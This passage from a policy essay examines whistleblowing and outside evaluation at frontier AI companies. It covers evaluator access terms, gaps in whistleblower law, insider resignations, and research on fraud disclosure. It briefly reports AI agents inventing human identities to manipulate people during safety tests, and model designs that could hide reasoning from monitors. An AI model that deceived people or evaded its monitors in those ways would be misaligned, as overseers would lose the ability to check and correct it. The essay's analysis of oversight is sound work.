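Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can often approve each member of an assessor's team and choose which staff the team meets. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Transluce says OpenAI checks team members for security risks and conflicts of interest. Screening for security risks is reasonable, but choosing which staff the team meets is harder to justify. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who uncovered the German wiki, argues that employees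 tell investigators what the investigation has missed. She adds that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

Apollo's terms also bar it from publishing anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects the company from rumours and misunderstandings, but it could also expose a whistleblower. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm this, OpenAI will know that somebody talked, and perhaps only a few approved people could have known. Apollo would do better to ask for the monitoring records first and find the gap itself.

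OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

One clear advantage of Transluce's terms is that its unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access to the committee. An approved employee who speaks to Transluce might therefore get information to directors without any executive editing it first.

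California sued OpenAI the same week. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as accusing the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. The lawsuit could eventually reveal more about how OpenAI treats internal warnings. By the end of November, OpenAI had not publicly explained what the three researchers did wrong, and no court appears to have ruled on their dismissals.

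### Would the law protect talking to an evaluator?

American whistleblower laws mostly don't protect employees who report concerns to an outside evaluator, because it is neither a regulator nor their employer. SB 53's list of recipients for protected disclosures doesn't include staff of the evaluator METR, even when the company has invited them to investigate. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code has a similar gap, and it covers only suspected violations of the law.

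The contents of the conversation matter too. The table shows how SB 53 would apply to the contacts the researchers have described, assuming all three counted as risk staff. A court with more facts might decide differently.

| Contact | Does the recipient qualify? | Does the content qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak's exchanges with METR and Greenblatt | No | Perhaps, if he described a specific and substantial danger |
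| Balesni sharing his proposal with Greenblatt | No | Probably not, since it argued for an industry rule |
| Balesni discussing the proposal with a board member and an executive | Probably | Perhaps, if he warned of a specific danger from a planned design |
| Wang reporting that she had opened the executive's email | Probably | No |

The researchers' best legal argument would therefore rest on what they told their own company. If Balesni could link his dismissal to his internal warning, the burden of proof would pass to OpenAI, which would have to show a court the evidence it has kept from the public. If that evidence is as strong as the company has suggested, OpenAI would probably win.

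An employee who plans to raise a danger with an evaluator can reduce their own risk by first emailing the same concern to a manager with the power to act on it. The law might then protect the email, though it still wouldn't protect the conversation with the evaluator.

British law offers a simpler solution by treating a report to an outsider as a report to the employer if the worker follows a procedure the employer has authorised. Google DeepMind could bring its London staff's reports to an evaluator under the law's protection by naming that evaluator in its whistleblowing procedure. The EU directive similarly lets a third party run a company's internal reporting channel. California could get the same result by adding company-appointed evaluators to SB 53's list of recipients. Companies might respond by appointing fewer evaluators or more docile ones, so the change would work best alongside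 a duty to appoint them.

### Rules that would have removed the ambiguity

OpenAI could have prevented much of the dispute by writing down a few rules before the Hugging Face investigation began.

Employees need to know which subjects they can discuss with outside evaluators. Anthropic lets staff discuss anything with METR apart from a short list of exclusions, so employees know that a conversation is allowed if it avoids those subjects. Under an approved-contacts system like Apollo's, an employee has to wonder whether each new person or question is permitted. However, Anthropic's approach lets more information reach outsiders and makes leaks harder to trace.

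Anthropic's list has a serious gap, however, because it excludes model architectures, which were the subject of the dispute at OpenAI. An Anthropic researcher who believed a new design would hide a model's reasoning could not explain the design to METR. A better rule would let staff describe a design's effects, such as how much misbehaviour the monitors miss, but not its technical details. If the effects looked bad enough, one or two evaluators with extra security checks could see those details.

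OpenAI also needed to name the approved channels. If it wanted every exchange with Greenblatt on its own Slack, it could have said so in one sentence in Korbak's instructions. A rule against disappearing messages would have protected him as well, because he could have shown investigators what he wrote.

Employees who are afraid of their managers may not speak frankly on a system those managers can search. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. A company could hold these interviews on its premises, let the evaluator keep the notes, and still forbid employees to send documents through personal apps.

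The rules should cover what happens when someone is accused of breaking them. OpenAI's leaders promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They could make that promise more credible by telling an accused employee in writing which information was involved and which rule applied. It would also help to let someone outside the Security team review the decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee already settles disputes with Transluce, and it could also hear appeals from staff who lose their jobs over contact with an evaluator.

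These rules would have helped Wang less, because by her account her dismissal had nothing to do with evaluators. They also would not have protected anyone who really had passed secrets to a reporter, but they would have made it much easier for colleagues to tell such a leak from an ordinary conversation with an investigator.

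## What happens after an insider speaks

For an insider's warning to lower the risk, somebody has to believe it, it has to reach somebody with power, and effective action has to follow. Several people from frontier AI companies spoke publicly in the autumn of 2026 and reached very large audiences, but most of what they asked for had not happened by December.

### What each recipient can check and compel

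The table is an inference from the powers each recipient has.

| Recipient | What it can check | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Any internal record and any employee's account | A halt to a launch or a training run, or an executive's dismissal |
| A regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand. The European AI Office can request documents and test a model | Fines and, in the EU, a model's withdrawal. California's officials can fine a company but can't stop a release |
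| A legislature | Documents and testimony, by subpoena if necessary | Attendance and answers. It can change a company's conduct only by passing a law |
| The press | Documents, and whether separate sources agree | Nothing |
| The public | Only what somebody has published | Nothing directly, though people can vote, protest or refuse to invest |

Formal power can fail when somebody tries to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

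A recipient with no formal power sometimes achieves more than one that has it. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew the terms it imposed on departing employees within days of a Vox story about them. But Vox had documents, OpenAI's staff were angry, and the change cost the company little compared with delaying a major model.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case a slowdown ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories that day, all of them at companies building frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*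 that the number had passed 1,200 by the next day.

The companies' leaders could agree to this easily because it did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to stop doing anything. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it. OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world would at some point need to pace AI development and that OpenAI hoped to contribute.

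Officials learned from the letter how many insiders were worried, which they could not have learned from one resignation. Signing was also fairly safe, because a company can hardly punish hundreds of its staff for agreeing with an executive. But an official convinced by the letter would still not have known which model to worry about, or why.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model absorbs vast amounts of data, for about three years at OpenAI and then a few months at Anthropic. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he first took his concerns to his bosses and considered moving to a safety job at the company, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the AI race. His thread on X drew nearly 76 million views within hours, according to International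 Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Coxon believed that researchers saw the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

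Very little of this was new. The thread (much of it reproduced in Croatian in Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*) consists mainly of judgements, and the incident it cites, the Hugging Face attack, had been reported seven weeks earlier. Coxon also wrote that executives and leading researchers spoke carefully in public but that he heard them express fear in private. He named nobody, so outsiders couldn't check this. Some leaders had already been blunt in public, however. Amodei, for example, had put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at one in four (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

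Coxon came closest to a disclosure in November, when he accused Anthropic of planning to start recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors, as early as 2027. He made the accusation in an interview with the news agency AFP (*'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, The Standard, 2026). An official could check a plan with a date by asking for the internal documents. But the article mentions no evidence for the accusation, and Anthropic had already written that its research might be heading that way. Coxon had published no cache of documents like the one Frances Haugen took from Facebook in 2021.

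### The replies from inside Anthropic

The most informative statement came from Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. On 9 September he wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not "yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to have one.

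A regulator or a director could check whether Anthropic has a plan by asking to see it, but nobody can check a personal probability. Hubinger also knew far more about the subject than a pretraining researcher who had been at the company for a few months.

Coxon's thread evidently prompted the statement, which opens with "Jacob is correct here", although Stanciuc calls it unprompted. Samuel Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on how people can supervise powerful models, added that worry about extinction tends to increase with seniority at AI companies. Hubinger did say that current models pose relatively little risk and that he was worried about later ones.

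### Washington in September

Politicians seemed to believe the warning. International Business Times quotes Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, calling Coxon's thread "highly concerning" and AI a "catastrophic risk". Bernie Sanders, on the left of the Senate, called for a pause until there were clear safety standards. Representative Lori Trahan said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines".

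On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and that Elon Musk posted "Dario is right". Within days, however, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

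Congress passed no legislation. The federal whistleblower bill stalled, and so did Cruz's talks with Senator Amy Klobuchar on a safety bill. In late November, Tam noted in *United States*, a lawyer's review of the new rules, that several bipartisan proposals would require audits, incident reports or ways to shut down dangerous systems, but that none had become law.

On 29 September Trump instead signed an agreement with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Associated Press describes it as voluntary and largely about measures such as internal and external safety audits, although it left room for later regulation. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

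The accord could still do some good if the auditors are competent and the companies let them work. But a company wouldn't break any law by ignoring it. An employee who found out would usually have only a broken promise to report, which most American whistleblower laws don't cover.

### The New York hearing

On 5 October Coxon testified before the New York City Council at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin. He said that on the current path humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. He thought a "kill switch" for rogue systems, one of the council's proposals, might help in the short term, but that a slowdown was necessary.

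The hearing shows that a legislature's subpoena power can help bring AI companies to testify but does not guarantee that they will comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. SpaceX's AI unit did not comply with a subpoena, and Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it.

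Menin then asked the executives to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations, replied "I don't know", and added that even a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe would be unacceptable. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* also reports that Dwyer was asked about the safety researchers OpenAI had just dismissed. She said she had not been involved and did not know whether they were dismissed over information they had shared. The council had questioned the company without hearing from anyone who knew the answer. A well-placed insider could have told the council beforehand whom to call and which document to ask for.

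One of Menin's bills would give whistleblowers a share of the fines and penalties that follow from their reports about AI companies.

### David Robinson's essay

Later that autumn David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and wrote an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to the Indian Express article *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

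Robinson objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards as problems emerge. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his view that this approach starts from "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wanted AI companies to draw on safety expertise from other fields, and to develop a science of how models behave when unobserved before building much more capable ones. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

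The passages in these two articles reveal no previously undisclosed incidents or test results. OpenAI has long described its approach as "iterative deployment", so Robinson was evaluating a known policy. His judgement deserves more weight than most because he wrote the safety reports and had seen what went into them. But he probably also knows facts that a regulator could use, such as what the company left out, how long the testers had, and who overruled whom.

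Robinson admitted that his resignation had become "something of a cliché". The first researcher to leave tells the public that some insiders are alarmed, but the tenth adds much less unless they bring a new fact.

### What followed and what the statements caused

A good deal of what happened after 8 September had started earlier, so Coxon can't be credited with all of it. Trahan had helped introduce the FRONTIER Act in July. Representative Ted Lieu called Coxon's thread "exhibit number 739" for passing an AI kill-switch bill, which suggests that he already supported one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said on a podcast in July that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". He had called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

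The agent incidents are a strong rival explanation for the political reaction. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) counts three major ones as of 9 September. In one, agents invented human identities and used them to manipulate people during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. News of the German wiki came out four days before Coxon resigned. Coxon wrote that incidents like the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more feasible.

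His influence is clearest where people responded to him directly. Hubinger and Marks probably would not have written what they did that week without him, and Menin invited him by name. His influence on Amodei's essay is harder to judge. The resignation came four days before the essay and may have affected its timing, but Amodei already held much the same view, having signed the July letter.

The November elections don't settle the matter. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, so many of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

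Investors could have made development more expensive, but they were not visibly deterred. In mid-November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering ever. It ended its first day of trading worth $1.3 trillion, below its $1.5 trillion valuation in the offering, but no evidence links the fall to Coxon. By then some of the attention had moved from his argument to his money. He had told an audience at Stanford that his OpenAI shares were "blood money" but that he liked money, and after some ridicule he promised to give their full value to AI safety organisations. He had left Anthropic before his shares there fully vested.

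Nobody has shown that any company delayed a model or changed a safeguard because of Coxon or Robinson. Their statements may matter more in the new Congress, where Democrats will have the power to issue subpoenas. Lau and colleagues quote Senator Ed Markey joking about how much paper will be needed. Former insiders could tell committees what to ask for.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

A few well-publicized resignations are weak evidence of what disclosures usually achieve, but research on corporate fraud covers many more cases. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) started from 2,171 American shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004. They kept cases against companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that judges had dismissed, that had settled for under $3 million or that looked frivolous, which left 216 alleged frauds.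 They read roughly 800 news articles on each to find out who first exposed it.

Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases, more than the auditors (10 per cent) or the SEC (7 per cent). The media and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each. Weighting the cases by fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24 per cent. The researchers credited each case only to whoever began exposing it, so they credited Enron to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the executive usually called its whistleblower.

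In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have lost their job, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. These are allegations from at most a few dozen people, but the concerns they raised apparently had some basis. In 45 per cent of the employee cases, the whistleblower had not come forward by name.

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare, where the False Claims Act often rewards whistleblowers, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average.

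Menin's bill follows the same logic, but the sums in AI safety law are much smaller. Even a 30 per cent share of the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53 would be only $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing OpenAI's exit terms.

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection from retaliation had any effect, but Congress passed the act in 2002 and their data end in 2004, so it had little time to work. Over the same period, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 per cent to 24 per cent, after a new standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. If the same holds for AI, another ban on retaliation might achieve less than a legal duty on outside evaluators to look for danger and report it. One study of accountants is weak evidence for that, but legislators could test it by writing the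 duty into an audit law.

### Internal reports, penalties and deterrence

Problems that a company fixes after an internal report rarely reach the newspapers, so the fraud study mostly misses them. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies. The reports covered harassment and workplace safety as well as accounting. A hotline company supplied the data without names or the text of the reports.

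The researchers found that companies with more internal reports tended to have fewer lawsuits and lower settlements. Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* gives figures from a 2018 version of the study, in which a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the internal reporting system went with 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and 9.1 per cent lower settlements. The effect is modest, and well-run companies may simply have both busier hotlines and fewer lawsuits.

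Reports to outsiders show the opposite pattern. In an article for NAVEX, a hotline vendor, the researchers cite work by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal that links external whistleblowing to more lawsuits and worse performance later. Publicity may cause the damage, but employees may also report externally mainly when the problem is severe and the company has ignored them.

Disclosures also appear to help the authorities. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) found that American enforcement actions for false financial reporting led to higher penalties, longer prison sentences for executives and a quicker start to proceedings when whistleblowers were involved. Some of this difference may arise because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst frauds. Wilde (2017) found that companies facing a whistleblower's allegation misreported their finances less than similar companies for at least two years afterwards.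 This supports the idea that managers behave better when they expect staff to talk, although the evidence comes from companies where staff had already done so.

### Nuclear power and aviation

Robinson wanted AI to have safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation. In both industries a regulator can inspect the work and stop it.

George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, found in 1992 that the company was moving hot fuel into a storage pool in a way its licence did not allow. He pressed his managers about it and then the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where some staff already knew. TIME put his story on its cover in March 1996. By the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of service, and the NRC would not let them restart without a vote by its commissioners. Two stayed shut for more than two years and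 the third never reopened. The NRC also made the company bring in outsiders to oversee how it treated employees who raised concerns.

Galatis had a great advantage over an AI researcher. The plant's licence limited what it could do, so he only had to show that the operator was breaching the licence, not that a meltdown was likely. Even so, the regulator, the strongest in this comparison, took years to act and did so only after the case appeared on a magazine cover.

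In a less encouraging example from aviation, Ed Pierson, a manager at Boeing's 737 factory, urged the company in June 2018 to stop the production line because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept it running. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration grounded the model only after the second crash, later than China and the European Union. Investigators mainly blamed flight-control software rather than the factory, so listening to Pierson might not have prevented the crashes. It is also unclear whether a regulator that investigated Boeing because of his warning would have found the software problem.

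### How far these findings carry over

Fraud leaves invoices and accounts, so investigators can usually establish afterwards what happened, and victims can often get some of their money back. Exposing a fraud three years late is still useful, and Dyck and colleagues would count the case as a detection, but a disclosure made three years after a catastrophe can't help the people who died in it.

The findings about whistleblowers themselves probably apply best to AI companies. AI employees have careers and mortgages, fear retaliation and learn of problems through their ordinary work, much as accountants do. The findings about what whistleblowing achieves apply less well, because penalties, settlements and prison sentences all come after the harm.

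The standard of proof is also different. A civil court decides whether fraud is more likely than not. But suppose a regulator must decide whether to delay a model that might cause 100,000 deaths. The delay would cost $200 million, and the regulator values preventing a death at $10 million. The delay is worthwhile if it prevents at least 20 expected deaths, which requires only a 1 in 5,000 chance that it would prevent a disaster the model would otherwise cause.

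Few officials would dare to stop a trillion-dollar company on evidence that weak, and their reluctance makes some sense. A regulator that acted on every such warning would be wrong 4,999 times out of 5,000, at a total cost of about $1 trillion. At these odds, the one success would be worth the same amount, but the companies and their customers would lose patience long before it came. A regulator with its own inspectors could discard most of the weak warnings before it stopped anything. American regulators have no inspectors inside AI companies, so they would have to judge an employee's word against the company's.

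## Whether exposing unrelated misconduct changes catastrophic risk

Insiders at frontier AI companies also learn about ordinary misconduct. They may know that a company trained a model on pirated books, overstated its revenue, ignored harassment or put young users at risk, or that its chief executive lied to directors. A disclosure of such misconduct can be true and important but provide no direct evidence about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or escape human control. People who fear a catastrophe disagree about whether such disclosures would reduce the risk.

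American law often protects reports of unrelated misconduct better than warnings of danger. Pirating books breaks a federal law, so section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would generally protect any employee who reported it to a manager or a government agency. An employee who reported a dangerous but lawful model would usually be protected only if they were one of the risk staff covered by SB 53. If scandals about copyright or money lowered catastrophic risk, many insiders could help more safely by exposing that misconduct than by warning about dangerous models.

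### The argument from character

Frontier AI companies largely write their own safety rules, and outsiders can check only some of what they do. Safety therefore depends a good deal on whether company leaders keep promises that outsiders can't check. A leader who lies about money might also lie about test results.

In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, asks readers to imagine a future OpenAI model that could enable a massive biological or cyber attack. He would not want Altman to decide alone whether it was fit for release. *A tale of two Sams*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares Altman with Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The post cites OpenAI's use of copyrighted work, its exit agreements and its imitation of Scarlett Johansson's voice as signs that Altman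 can't be trusted with a technology that might cause human extinction.

Two watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, collected similar material in a 2025 report, "The OpenAI Files". According to Fortune (2025), the report questioned the integrity of some of OpenAI's leaders and the company's commitment to safety. In a Tech Oversight Project press release (2025), the group's director, Sacha Haworth, urged lawmakers to be as wary of OpenAI as they have become of other big technology companies.

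How much a scandal should lower trust in a company depends on how much more common such scandals are at untrustworthy companies than at trustworthy ones. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a company would break its safety promises under pressure. If companies that would break their promises are twice as likely to have pirated books as companies that would keep them, learning that the company pirated books should raise the official's estimate to 67 per cent. But if nearly every AI company has pirated books, and those that would break their promises are only 1.1 times as likely to have done it, the estimate should rise to 52 per cent.

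A broken safety promise is much stronger evidence. If it were ten times as likely at an untrustworthy company as at a trustworthy one, the estimate would reach 91 per cent. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, set up to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told *The New Yorker* that it got between 1 and 2 per cent, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. An insider who could prove such a shortfall would tell a regulator more about OpenAI's safety promises than one who proved copyright infringement.

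### Turning distrust into action

Distrust of an AI company lowers catastrophic risk only if it leads somebody to act. A commenter on *A tale of two Sams* suggested making OpenAI "toxic to invest in or do business with", so that better-governed rivals would gain and other companies would have a reason to improve. The post's author preferred to stigmatise the entire AI industry. The two strategies conflict, because the commenter's plan works only if at least one AI company looks respectable.

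A scandal can also deter people from joining a company. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* criticises a careers charity for listing jobs at OpenAI without warning applicants about its safety failures or its treatment of staff. The person who runs the board agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness", but the charity had decided to keep the listings. A boycott might backfire, since the people most likely to join it care about safety and are also the employees most likely to notice a danger and report it.

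Lawsuits and investigations can force a company to hand over documents, including some that have little to do with the original complaint. In 2024 Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and by then owned a competitor, sued OpenAI, Altman and others, accusing them of betraying the company's nonprofit mission (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). The case was largely about money and control, but the evidence included private text messages, emails and the journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Former directors also testified about why they had dismissed Altman.

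The Standard's *Musk's failed court attack on OpenAI could leave lasting scars* reports that Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk himself, who said Altman had misled or lied to people. Altman testified that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. The verdict on 18 May 2026 did not settle whether he was. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge adopted its finding and dismissed his claims.

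James Rubinowitz, a trial lawyer quoted by The Standard, thought the verdict removed the largest legal threat to an OpenAI IPO but that the damaging documents would stay in the public record. Regulators and investors can now read evidence that OpenAI would not have volunteered. However, Altman kept his job, and the company left the trial in a stronger legal position.

### How exposure can fail or backfire

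Exposing unrelated misconduct can leave catastrophic risk unchanged. If customers leave the company for a rival with the same safety practices, the risk moves to the rival. A fine may be too small to change how the company operates. If a Senate committee holds only one AI hearing in a month and uses it to discuss chatbots and erotica, it won't examine the theft of model weights at a hearing that month. Once the company has corrected the misconduct, it may also look reformed even if its safety testing is no better.

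Exposure may also weaken a more careful company if customers and officials don't allow for how open it is. A company that keeps good records and lets its staff criticise it will probably have more scandals than a secretive rival that behaves worse.

### The removal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. One of them, Helen Toner, testified in 2026 that the decision had no single cause. She described a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). She said a starting point was when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, told her about his concerns.

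Sutskever had compiled about 70 pages of Slack messages and sent them to other directors as disappearing messages. *The New Yorker* also obtained notes Dario Amodei wrote before he left to found Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the magazine's description of the documents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". None was conclusive alone. For example, Altman had allegedly offered two people the same job and told contradictory stories about who would appear on a live stream. Sherry cites a report that some directors felt they knew too little about Altman's investments to tell how he might profit from OpenAI's deals.

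Some of the allegations concerned safety. An employee asked Tasha McCauley, another director, whether she knew about "the breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early version of ChatGPT without a required safety review. Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it, according to the *New Yorker* passage in Mowshowitz's post. So this case is only partly about unrelated misconduct, which ought to make it a favourable test of whether exposing dishonesty makes AI safer.

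The board had the power to fire Altman and did so, but it published almost none of its evidence, saying only that he had not been consistently candid. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire Altman and the staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to go. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days. If he and the employees had left for Microsoft, they could have continued much the same work at a company with no nonprofit board above it.

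Altman remained chief executive, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, lost their board seats. The new board's inquiry into Altman's conduct produced no public report, and some directors later told *The New Yorker* that another investigation might be needed. OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in 2024. No law changed as a direct result. Parmy Olson, in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* (2026), sees little chance of another such dismissal, because the current directors are pressing the company harder for returns to investors.

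Showing employees the evidence about the India release might have made them slower to side with Altman and changed the result, though many also had money at stake in a planned share sale. Mowshowitz thinks the allegations add up to a clear pattern of lying, even though none is decisive. He still believes Altman's account of how he and Musk fell out over Musk's, so evidence that a leader is often dishonest doesn't settle every dispute against him.

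### Suchir Balaji and the copyright lawsuits

Suchir Balaji spent nearly four years as a researcher at OpenAI, where he helped gather data for training its models. He left in August 2024 and told *The New York Times* that October that the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. He also published an analysis explaining why he thought fair use, the usual legal defence, did not apply. The newspaper was already suing OpenAI, and its lawyers named him as someone who might hold relevant documents. He died that November, aged 26. San Francisco's medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute.

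Bloomberg's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by the whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, names Balaji as an example of the insiders the public has to rely on. But people already knew that AI companies trained on copyrighted work. They disputed whether this was legal, which a researcher's opinion couldn't settle. There is no public sign that his claims changed OpenAI's leadership or its safety testing, and no court appears to have ruled on them.

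The wider copyright fight could still affect how fast AI develops. Blake Reid, opening a conference recorded in Silicon Flatirons' *AI and the Future of Copyright Politics* (2026), counted more than 50 high-stakes copyright lawsuits in the United States. He said potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars and that courts could order companies to destroy their models.

Some people who fear extinction want to use such cases to slow AI companies down. Manifund's funding proposal *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling* argues that this would give safety researchers time to develop methods of control, or to discover that control is impossible. The strategy has one advantage over a scandal at a single company. A Supreme Court ruling against unlicensed training would apply to every developer in the United States, so the work could not simply move to an American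 rival.

The more likely result of a copyright case is a payment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that thinks the developers have the better legal argument, expects the existing cases to be mostly about leverage in settlement talks, and notes that developers are signing as many licensing deals as they can. A company with a licence can keep training, and paying authors doesn't make its model safer. EFF also warns that broad licensing requirements could shut out small developers and entrench the largest companies. Regulators would then have fewer companies to watch for catastrophic risks, but each would hold more power.

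Anthropic's settlement shows that a large payment can change little. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries. It had to destroy the pirated files but could keep its models. The payment equalled 5 per cent of the $30 billion it raised from investors in February 2026. The settlement did not visibly weaken Anthropic, but it did penalise a company that is arguably more careful than its main rival, OpenAI, which has given an outside evaluator less access.

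### Frances Haugen

Frances Haugen had much better evidence than most whistleblowers. Before leaving Facebook in 2021, she copied thousands of pages of internal documents, which she gave to Congress, the SEC and *The Wall Street Journal*. In them, Facebook researchers had written that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. The company objected that the figure covered only girls who already reported such problems.

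Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within two weeks of the first articles. The scandal also gave officials a reason to demand more documents. State attorneys general announced an investigation that November, and in October 2023 dozens of states sued the company, which was by then called Meta and which Mark Zuckerberg still ran. In Congress, senators introduced the Kids Online Safety Act a few months after Haugen testified. It passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024 but expired when the House did not take it up before that Congress ended.

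Other insiders spoke after Haugen. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in 2023 that Meta had ignored his warnings about harm to teenagers. He might have come forward anyway, but he could see that senators had listened to her. But current and former Meta employees alleged in 2025 that after Haugen's leak the company's lawyers had begun screening, and sometimes blocking, research on children's safety. Meta denied suppressing research. If the allegation is right, Haugen's disclosure may have encouraged more insiders to speak, but it also left them with less research to use as evidence.

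Meta now trains powerful AI models, but nothing public suggests that Haugen's disclosures changed how it tests them for catastrophic risk. Even the states' lawsuit came two years later, and an indirect effect that took as long could easily come too late to influence the decisions that mattered.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

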